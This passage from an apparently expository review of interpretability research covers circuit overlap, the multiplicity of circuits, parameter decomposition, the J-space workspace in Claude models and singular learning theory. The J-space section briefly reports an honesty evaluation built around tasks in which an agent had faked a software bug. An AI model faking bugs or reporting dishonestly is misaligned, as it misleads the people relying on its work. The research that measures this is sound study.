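They found each circuit with a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient at several points between the contrasting prompt and the original, and they kept the top 2.5% of edges. To compare two circuits' structure, they divided the number of edges the circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 20 edges overlap by 20/180, or 11%. To compare what the circuits do, they ran one task's circuit on another task's prompts.

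Structural overlap was generally low, but higher between the two versions of the sums. The table gives some of Qwen3-8B's functional scores, on the same scale as before.

| Circuit found on | Sums in numerals | Sums in words | Spelling out sums | "Is" or "are" | "He" or "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
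| Spelling out sums | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| "Is" or "are" | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| "He" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

The circuit for sums written in numerals does almost as well on sums written in words as the circuit found for those sums, so it doesn't depend much on how the sums are written. It doesn't help with verbs or pronouns. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely dissociated.

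The bottom two rows fit that conclusion less well. The verb circuit recovers 0.24 on sums in numerals, which is 40% of what the arithmetic circuit recovers. In four of the five models, the three purely linguistic circuits scored between 0.14 and 0.35 on these sums, compared with about 0.6 for the arithmetic circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, the linguistic circuits scored below 0.1. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for naming categories did better on sums (0.29) than on verbs (0.07) or pronouns (0.08). The separation is therefore mostly one-way, since the linguistic circuits contain something that the sums use, while the arithmetic circuits lack something that the linguistic tasks require. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a small set of edges may route information for many tasks, in which case low structural overlap doesn't show that two mechanisms are independent.

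The spelling circuit, at a fixed size, also did surprisingly well on sums. Spelling circuits transferred less when each was instead the smallest that scored at least 0.85 on spelling, so the fixed-size circuit had probably included edges that spelling didn't need.

Linguists have pointed out that sums and sentences both have nested parts, so the study included a parsing task for each. The models had to identify which part of a sum to calculate first in one task, and the main word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence in the other. In Qwen3-8B, each parsing circuit scored below 0.2 on the other's task. This is some evidence against a shared parser, but the sum-parsing circuit also contributed little to ordinary sums (0.24). The models may have no separate parsing step for arithmetic, in which case the two domains would have no parser to share.

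### Many circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied the opposite case, in which several structures have the same function. They argue that researchers have tacitly assumed each task has a unique or nearly unique circuit, and they call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis. Most of their tests use GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task.

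They searched for sheaves. A sheaf is a circuit that can do the task even when the experimenter sets everything outside it to zero. Their search gives every edge an adjustable number that controls whether it stays, and uses gradient descent to minimise

L = L(fidelity) + λ₁L(sparsity) + λ₂L(completeness) + λ₃L(overlap)

The fidelity term rewards right answers, and the sparsity term penalises extra edges. The completeness term favours sheaves whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The overlap term, which is new, penalises edges that an earlier sheaf used.

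The search found one sheaf with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every sheaf was more than 91% accurate.

The overlap is low partly because of the penalty. When Chen and colleagues ran the search twice without it, from different random starting points, the two indirect-object sheaves overlapped by 18.5%. This graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, so two random sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges would share about 46. Even the pair found with the penalty shares twice that many.

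The few edges that the two sheaves share may also be important. Without the first sheaf, the model scored 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges. Removing the first sheaf seems to disable the second as well. Either the second sheaf needs the 96 shared edges, or other edges left in the model interfere with it once the first sheaf is gone.

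The sheaves differ more in their wiring than in their components. The pair overlaps by 64% when we count heads and MLP blocks instead of edges. Each sheaf uses about 70% of these components, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 54%.

### The three-edge sheaf

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times. Together the sheaves used 7,382 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all 20. The researchers stress how small this common core is, but 20 random sets of this size would almost never share even one edge, so the core needs explaining.

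An 11-edge intersection of the sheaves still predicted the right name more than 90% of the time. With only three of those edges, accuracy was 86.7%. The three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to one attention head in a late layer, and from that head to the output.

Wang and colleagues classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. The sheaf includes the edge that determines what the head copies, but no edge that could direct its attention to particular words. The repeated name appears twice in the prompt, so a head that spreads its attention over the whole text would probably lower that name's score more than the other name's. If this is right, the three edges produce the correct answer without the steps that make the full circuit interesting, such as directing the name movers' attention away from the repeated name.

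Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, and removing all three reduced it to 31.2%, which is worse than guessing. This is odd for a chain, because breaking one link should do as much damage as breaking two.

Chen and colleagues argue that even the core of three edges is not essential. When they divided the prompts by whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause, they found sparse, accurate circuits for each half that avoided all three edges. The core had looked indispensable on the undivided prompts. Removing all three edges from the sheaves they had already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and when they excluded the edges from a new search, they found no circuit more than 80% accurate.

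I don't think it shows that. If the repeated name always comes second, a circuit can succeed by outputting the first name every time, without detecting the repetition. Splitting the prompts may have replaced the original task with two easier ones.

### The subset-sum argument

To explain these results, Chen and colleagues propose the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. It holds that a task has several faithful mechanisms with little overlap, and that the model's behaviour emerges from many partly redundant mechanisms working together. They support it with a theorem based on the number of possible circuits. The argument has five steps:

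1. Assume that each edge makes a roughly fixed contribution to the model's outputs on each prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions.
2. Divide the range of possible sums into small cells of width δ.
3. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell, and their effects on every output differ by at most δ.
4. If a cell contains more circuits than could overlap heavily with any one of them, it must contain two with little overlap.
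5. If the model's preferred answer leads by a margin γ, and a circuit changes each output by less than γ/2, the answer stays the same.

For example, 20 edges can form 184,756 different circuits of 10 edges. Suppose the task has one output, and each edge changes it by at most 1. The effects of a circuit's edges then sum to between −10 and 10. Dividing this range into cells of width 0.1 gives at most 201 cells, so some cell must contain at least 920 circuits. With two outputs, there are 201² = 40,401 cells, or about 4.6 circuits per cell on average. With three, there are more than 8 million cells, and we can no longer guarantee that any two circuits share one.

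The theorem's main limitation is that every output on every prompt adds a dimension. The graph in the proof has one edge for each head and MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The formula allows at least two cells per dimension, so once we track 156 numbers, such as one score on each of 156 prompts, low-overlap circuits might still exist but are no longer guaranteed.

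There is also a gap between the third step and the fifth. Two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but both could disagree with the full model. The proof assumes that the circuits' outputs stay close enough to the full model's, which is much of what we wanted to know. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which many circuits would match, and the experiments have to show whether GPT-2 meets them.

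### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can list all the candidate explanations instead of searching for a few. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to test whether only one explanation meets the standards of mechanistic interpretability. When only one does, they call it identifiable, a term borrowed from statistics.

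One strategy, "where-then-what", first finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then works out what its parts compute. Another, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that were perfectly accurate on their own, and each had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. With the other strategy, they tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to align them with the network, including at least one for each algorithm.

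One neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, *a* and *b*, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. If we count 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If we count only 2 as "on", it computes AND. Our interpretations of later neurons have to be consistent with this choice, but the network as a whole can still have several consistent interpretations.

The number of explanations grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond four gates had no detectable further effect. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few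 layers alone.

These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is. A circuit with one idle edge added counts as a new circuit, and the OR and AND readings above are both correct descriptions of where *a* + *b* passes a threshold. Still, many of the explanations describe different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and the usual scores can't distinguish between them.

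### One task may be several

One function may also seem to have several structures because we have grouped together functions that the network performs separately. People choose the task labels, as the psychologists chose their lists of skills.

Rai and colleagues showed that a faithfulness score doesn't reveal this mistake. The circuit they found on the mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit. On binding it scored 0.70, higher than the binding circuit's 0.60. Someone who didn't know about the mixture would have seen one circuit with good scores and might have looked for one algorithm.

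They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variations on four tasks, changing features such as the number of people in a sentence or the grammar. In three models, they tested whether a circuit found on one variation worked about as well on a second variation as the second variation's own circuit. Of 136 pairs of variations, 43 passed this test in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither.

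When a circuit for one task works on another but not the reverse, one mechanism may include the other. In Llama, for instance, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two failed on three. The differences were more gradual in entity binding. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth, and circuits for neighbouring positions shared more edges than circuits for distant ones. This could be a single mechanism that changes with position, so I wouldn't count these circuits as eight separate mechanisms.

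Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which groups prompts without relying on labels before searching for circuits. Their version scores every edge on each prompt, clusters the prompts with similar scores, and finds a circuit for each cluster. It separated different tasks perfectly. It also put the two variations in different clusters for all seven pairs that had failed in both directions, although the resulting circuits clearly specialized in different variations for only four. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses, which seems right because the edge scores may themselves be misleading.

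### Is there a fact about the structure?

It is tempting to conclude from all this that there is no fact about which structure performs a task. The argument would go roughly like this:

- Several different structures pass our tests for performing the task.
- If there were a fact about which structure performs it, our tests would single that structure out.
- So there is no such fact.

Chen and colleagues take the more moderate view that each circuit is causally relevant and is one valid realisation among many. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether a unique explanation is possible, and point out that physicists use two formulations of mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions.

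**Redundancy is a property of the network.** The second premise assumes that only one structure can perform a task. Suppose an output switches on when at least 10 of 100 identical neurons are active, and all 100 become active whenever the output should switch on. Any 10 neurons are enough, so there are more than 17 trillion sufficient sets of 10, many of which share no neurons. A search for the smallest circuit could return a different set every time. But we can describe the network completely by saying that 100 neurons contribute equally and 10 are enough. The structure in the intact network is the whole population, and each circuit the search finds is a sample of 10 neurons from it.

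This reply works only if the alternatives contribute in the intact network. A sheaf's success shows that it can do the task when everything else is set to zero, which is far from normal operation. Chen and colleagues say that their alternatives are already active in ordinary runs, unlike backup heads that take over after damage. To establish that, we would need to measure what each one contributes while the others are running. The three-edge sheaf might contribute little, or even make the right answer less likely.

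Two circuits can carry out the same algorithm using different edges. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make it possible to test for this without knowing the algorithm. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their test makes variants of two networks by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. It then measures how often each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, this should happen only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case, 0.8 if each network is closer to its own variant 60% of the time, and 0 if it always is.

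Sun and Toneva first built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each, with different weights and architectures. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

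They also compared real language models on the indirect-object task. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. The larger Pythia models need more components than the smaller ones, even though the algorithm appears to be the same.

This supports the reply only indirectly, because it compares different models, not rival circuits within one model. The test also made its language-model variants by changing components outside the known circuits, so it relies on the circuits that Chen and colleagues question. Running both of their sheaves on prompts that also repeat the other name, which disrupt the full model, would be a more direct check. If these prompts disrupted only one sheaf, the two would probably be using different methods.

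Stricter criteria may remove some candidates, because the tests in these studies are quite lenient. In the indirect-object experiments, a sheaf only has to prefer one name to another, so it can distort every other prediction and still score 100%. Chen and colleagues tried another search method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. When the circuits only had to do the task, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, that overlap rose to 34%.

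That is a large improvement in agreement, but a stricter test can also change which behavior the circuit has to reproduce. The circuits that matched all the probabilities had about 500 edges on average, compared with 320 under the less strict test, and some of the extra edges may handle words that have nothing to do with choosing a name.

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit does not single out one explanation either, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it has one more node than a completely different one. They think it more promising to require an explanation to account for all of the network's states or to pass several kinds of test. The maps from activations to algorithms also need limits, because without them almost any algorithm fits the network.

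None of these criteria has yet reduced the candidates to one in a language model, and perhaps none will. But researchers can use the overlap penalty to check a claim that a particular circuit is *the* circuit for a task. They can search again with its edges penalised and see whether they find another circuit that performs the same function in the intact model.

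## Distributed structures reported in trained networks

A circuit search starts with a task and a fixed set of nodes. Some researchers start instead with the weights, the activations or the training loss, and look for patterns that aren't tied to a single task. Four of their findings are good tests of the working definition because the patterns span many neurons, heads or layers.

### Splitting up the weights

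Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a network's activations, while parameter decomposition divides its weights into pieces that each do a small part of the computation.

We can do this by hand for the earlier network, whose two neurons, h₁ and h₂, hold the sum and the difference of two inputs, each divided by √2. We split the weights into two pieces, one for each input. The first adds x₁/√2 to both neurons. The second adds x₂/√2 to h₁ and subtracts it from h₂. For the input (3, 0), the second piece adds nothing to either neuron, so we can remove it. If we split the weights by neuron instead, (3, 0) needs both pieces. When x₁ and x₂ are rarely both nonzero, splitting by input lets us explain most cases with fewer pieces.

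Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a whole language model. Half of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They built on two methods from 2025. The first, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, used pieces as large as the whole network, which takes too much memory for big models. The second, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), used rank-one matrices, which read from one direction and write to one direction, as the two pieces above do. The 2026 method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), also uses rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, and works as follows:

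1. Write each weight matrix as W = Σ uvᵀ + Δ, where v is the direction a subcomponent reads, u is the direction it writes, and Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. There can be more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.
2. Train a second network to predict how much each subcomponent matters at each token position. This causal importance, g, runs from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed).
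3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its g and 1. A needed subcomponent stays at full strength, while an unneeded one can have any strength from 0 to 1.
4. Run the model with these altered weights and compare its predictions with the original's. Adjust the subcomponents and the importances to bring the two closer, with penalties for high importances, for subcomponents that many inputs need, and for a large Δ.

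SPD chooses the strengths in step 3 at random. VPD also uses gradient ascent to find strengths that do as much damage as possible, and it adds the penalty on frequently needed subcomponents.

VPD requires that unneeded subcomponents can be removed in *any* combination without changing the output. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5, so VPD should count both as needed. If we only tested removing all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents at once, we could wrongly count both as unneeded.

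Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, the decomposition used about 10,000, with an average of 205 at each token position. When they repeated it with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all their features, however many they were given. The VPD count therefore seems to depend more on the model than on dictionary size, which is encouraging given the trouble that feature splitting causes for sparse autoencoders.

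### One behaviour across several heads

The clearest distributed structure in this model concerns attention to recent tokens. Several heads in the second layer attend to the previous token, although researchers usually attribute this behavior to a single "previous-token head" and one head in that layer is an obvious candidate. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents with substantial weight in several heads, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, which together determine how strongly each token attends to others. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other subcomponents of the query matrix had almost no effect.

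A search that used heads as nodes would have split this pattern across several components. The ablation shows that the pattern directs attention, but not what the model does with the information the heads bring in. Each head seems to read from a largely different part of the residual stream, so the heads may not be redundant copies.

It is harder to judge how isolated these subcomponents are. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When all but six subcomponents are switched off, this rises to 0.895. Four of the six carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and promote pronouns. But when an adversary chooses how far to switch the other subcomponents back on, the probability drops below 0.0005. With a larger graph of 150 subcomponents, the probability under this kind of attack is 0.443.

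The six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but they don't suppress other pathways that favour different words. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, since most searches don't test such combinations. The three-edge sheaf for the indirect-object task may be an example. But an adversary can create combinations of strengths that never occur in the intact network, where every subcomponent runs at full strength, so the graph of 150 may include some subcomponents that matter only under attack.

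### How faithful the decomposition is

The decomposed model performs nearly as well as the original when all its subcomponents are at full strength, with a loss of 2.72 against 2.71. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The subcomponents that VPD marks as unneeded therefore still contribute to the model's performance.

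The decomposition also fails under stronger attacks. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search to 40 after 320 steps. Setting every weight matrix to zero gave a divergence of 67. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but the amount of robustness required affects which subcomponents count as needed.

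They also used the decomposition to edit the model. They chose a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed the direction it writes so that the model would finish them with "o". The edit worked, which supports their account of what the subcomponent does. However, conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. They also admit they picked emoticons because the relevant subcomponents looked unusually clean.

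VPD assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, so it has no basis for dividing a computation that uses all of the weights on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of the activation they read.

### The J-space

Global workspace theory holds that specialised systems working in parallel do most of the brain's processing, and that we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of these systems can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something that plays a similar role in Anthropic's Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

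They started with representations that a model could put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream would affect its final state at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

J is a Jacobian, a matrix of rates of change. Multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final state into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Increasing activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely on average to output "spider" now or later. Averaging matters because a direction that promotes "spider" in only one sentence might have some other role.

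There are more of these directions than dimensions, so they may span the entire residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points formed by adding positive amounts of a few directions, usually no more than 25. It is therefore a set of sparse mixtures and has no neurons or dimensions of its own. It carries meaningful content from a little over a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output. About 25 directions are active at a typical position, and they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

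### Swapping a spider for an ant

The sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to think of a spider without naming it. In the middle layers, "spider" is one of the most active directions in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it with "ant" by changing the activation h to

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the two directions, c holds the amount of each in h, and σ swaps the two amounts. If h contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", h′ contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything outside those two directions stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

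On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden step worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model uses the hidden step to work out the answer, and that the swap's effect did not come from the "spider" direction already containing some of the answer "8".

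The same swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the capital, language or continent that the model named, depending on the question. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them within it in a way that doesn't match the number words.

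Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether any direction associated with a concept would work equally well. They obtained representations of concepts by another method and divided each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. When they asked the model to think of something and name it, swapping the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

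The test changed the J-space part of the representation and the remainder by equal amounts. This favours the J-space part, which held only 6–7% of the variance and so is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder. The test shows that J-space directions have more effect for their size, but not how much they contribute at their normal strength.

They also divided the representations of hidden steps in this way. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but kept the concept's J-space directions at their original values, the rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space in later layers.

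### What the model can do without it

To find out which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to near zero, but the model could still judge grammar, classify sentiment and find an answer in a passage almost as well as before.

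In another experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the name of the language in the J-space. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been active in the J-space in both cases, so the model had the same information available each time but used the J-space copy only for some tasks.

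The J-space is therefore partly isolated, in that removing it spares many functions. Removing it also impairs a variety of others, including translation and summarising, on which the heavily ablated Sonnet did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's description of Claude as still interacting normally without its J-space is generous given that result. The experiments don't test whether the J-space could work alone, but it presumably couldn't, since other processes have to write to it and read from it.

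A training experiment also supports the claimed function. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful ethical answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They tested it without interruptions on tasks where an agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although they hadn't trained it to behave differently in these situations. Removing directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the score to 0.22. On a second test of honesty, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

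### Objections to calling it a workspace

The name "workspace" implies more than the experiments show. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer has no obviously separate processors competing to enter a workspace, and no recurrent loops within a single pass to broadcast its contents back. They found that a mixture of two country names settles on one or the other at about the layer where the J-space becomes meaningful. This resembles "ignition", the sudden amplification of one interpretation that global workspace theory predicts in the brain, but they say it's unclear how closely.

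Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, examine the comparison as neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. They exchanged several rounds of questions with a researcher on the project before publication, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response. Another commentary, *J-Space*, published on Hugging Face, concludes that the research demonstrates neither subjective experience nor its absence. The working definition doesn't depend on whether a model is conscious, because a structure can help the model reason either way.

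The definition of the J-space draws its boundary imprecisely. Its directions correspond to single tokens, so the basic method misses concepts that take several tokens to write. The limit of 25 directions is also somewhat arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-space as an approximation of an underlying workspace, and some of their evidence supports this. In the early workspace layers, the MLP blocks amplified certain sparse-autoencoder features more than the J-space directions. The experiments are good evidence that something in these layers has the function Gurnee and colleagues describe, but weaker evidence that the J-space's boundaries are exactly right.

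### Counting characters on a curve

A language model receives tokens rather than characters, yet it can continue a text whose lines all have about the same width. To do this, it must add up the lengths of the tokens on the current line and judge whether the next word will fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the line's character count as a position along a curve in activation space. A curve is a simple example of a manifold, a shape that looks flat if we zoom in far enough.

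A simplified version shows why a curve is useful. Suppose we represent counts from 0 to 40 as points on a semicircle:

p(c) = (cos 4.5c°, sin 4.5c°)

Each count c is represented by a point p(c) on a unit circle, with 0 at (1, 0), 20 at (0, 1), and 40 at (−1, 0). To compare c with the line width w, the network can take the dot product of p(c) and p(w), which is cos(4.5(w − c)°). This is largest when the line is exactly full. If the network first rotates p(c) by 22.5°, the dot product is largest when five characters remain. If the counts were stored along a straight line through zero, the dot product would be proportional to c × w, so it would keep growing with c instead of peaking at the end of the line.

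Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues report that attention heads in the real model similarly "twist" the curves to estimate how much room is left. They tested this account with causal interventions and found character sequences that disrupt the count, so their evidence goes beyond showing that the count is readable.

Sparse autoencoders find features related to the count, each active over a limited range. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. In a simplified example, one feature might represent counts around 20 and another counts around 25. A count of 22 would then be roughly 60% of the first plus 40% of the second.

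Such a list can reproduce the activations well, but it leaves out the order of the features, such as the fact that 20 is next to 25 and far from 40. The rotation above is a single rule that moves every point five characters along. Describing the same operation with features takes a long table of rules, such as turning "around 20" into "around 25". A larger dictionary might have a feature for every two or three characters instead of every five, which would make the table longer even though the network hadn't changed. The features are useful for locating the curve, but the curve gives a shorter description of what the heads do.

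*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-wrapping setup on openly available models. It reports features whose activity rises to a peak and then falls as the position increases. A linear test can miss these features completely. For example, if a feature's activity peaks at 20 and falls off evenly towards 0 and 40, its correlation with the count is zero when all counts are equally common. Automatic descriptions of the features also often omitted their role in counting. The models varied in how well they placed line breaks, and size alone didn't determine this.

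### One count, two routes

The J-space experiments also tested counting. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a passage, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. Replacing every count in the forties there with one in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S, so it affected the count even when the model didn't state it.

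The counting mechanism can therefore guide line breaks without the J-space. This is good evidence of partial isolation, though researchers traced the curve in a different Claude model. The experiments also show that the two kinds of structure can share information, but not how the count gets from a form that guides line breaks to one that the model can report.

### Structure in the loss landscape

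The methods described so far all pick out something inside the network, such as a subcomponent, a set of directions or a curve. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory developed by Sumio Watanabe, suggests a way to detect structure without picking out any parts.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use "internal structure" to mean the algorithms and representations that a network acquires in training. This includes circuits, but the researchers expect most learned algorithms to be less tidy than ordinary programs, and often to be collections of partial programs and rules of thumb. They think this structure reflects patterns in the training data, and that more important patterns become more deeply embedded in the network.

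The theory's main measurement is the local learning coefficient, λ. Roughly, it measures how precisely training has to set the weights. Take all the weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of theirs. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks approximately as

volume ∝ ε^λ

A low λ means that many changes to the weights barely increase the loss, which in the theory is a sign that the network's solution is simple.

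The earlier network with output af + bg is a convenient example. The right answer is always f, and when the two signals are independent, the loss is

L = ½[(1 − a)² + b²]

The settings with a loss below ε form a disc with an area of 2πε, so λ = 1. Now suppose that f and g are always equal. The output is (a + b)f, and the loss becomes

L = ½(1 − a − b)²

Raising a and lowering b by the same amount now leaves the loss unchanged. The good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. If we tighten ε from 0.01 to 0.0001, the disc's area becomes 100 times smaller, but the strip's area becomes only 10 times smaller. The network still has two weights, but they count as one for this purpose. We can work this out without deciding what each part of the network does.

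The example also shows that λ depends on the data as well as the weights. The values a = 1 and b = 0 are perfect in both cases, but λ changes when the relation between f and g changes.

### A simpler solution can win

The coefficient also helps to predict which of two solutions a learner will prefer. In Bayesian inference, the learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it with each example. After n examples, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lower value of

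n × loss + λ log n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 20. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 145 and 238, so the simple solution is favored even though it is less accurate. With 100,000 examples, they are about 11,058 and 10,230, so the complex one is favored. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution might be one the developers didn't want, such as a crude approximation of human values.

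The result applies to Bayesian inference, but developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which doesn't necessarily find the same solutions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue from experiments that the theory is still a useful guide. They cite two 2024 studies in which small language models first learned patterns in pairs of neighbouring tokens, then in longer sequences, and later learned to continue repeated text and match nested brackets. This fits the idea that structure builds up in stages.

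However, researchers can't determine what a new structure does from a single λ for the whole network. In the example above, λ is ½ whether f detects cats or closing brackets. Two networks could also have the same λ and compute their answers differently. If λ changes during training, the network has probably reorganised, but researchers need other methods to find out what has changed.

The "embryology" study described at the start comes from the same line of research and gets closer to individual structures by measuring each attention head separately. To show that its cluster of heads for spaces and line breaks has a function, researchers would still need to intervene on the cluster and check whether the model then handles spacing differently.

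The table compares the four findings with the five terms of the working definition. Only the last finding shows a pattern but not yet a function. The same is true of the many subcomponents from parameter decomposition that researchers have labelled from examples but not tested.

| Finding | Isolation | Pattern | Function | Achieves it? | One or more functions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter subcomponents | Partial. Many can be removed on a given input, but some combinations of removals break the model | Rank-one pieces of weight matrices, often spread over several heads | Varies, e.g. directing attention to recent tokens | Yes for some that researchers ablated or edited | Some seem to have two |
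| J-space | Partial. Removing it spares grammar and simple classification but harms many other tasks | Sparse mixtures of word-related directions in the middle layers | Holding concepts for reports and reasoning | Yes, from swaps and ablations, though its boundaries are approximate | Several |
| Counting curve | Partial. Line breaks don't depend on the count in the J-space | A curve in activation space | Tracking the position in a line | Yes, from interventions | At least one, placing line breaks |
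| Low or changing λ | Not measured | The shape of the loss around the trained weights | None identified | Not shown | Unknown |

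## Goals and search: structures defined by their function

Circuit researchers usually find the parts of a circuit before naming them. For instance, they called certain attention heads "name movers" after seeing them copy names. But people also talk about an AI system's objective, planner or search process when nobody has yet found such a thing in its weights. To look for one, a researcher first says what the structure would have to do, then works out which properties anything with that job must have, and then looks for something in the network that has them.

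The forum post *Trying to isolate objectives* uses the term "high-level interpretability" for starting with a description of what a structure does and then looking for it in the network, whereas low-level interpretability builds up from components. The high-level method suits spread-out structures because the description doesn't have to specify where in the network they are. The risk is that nothing in the network fits the description.

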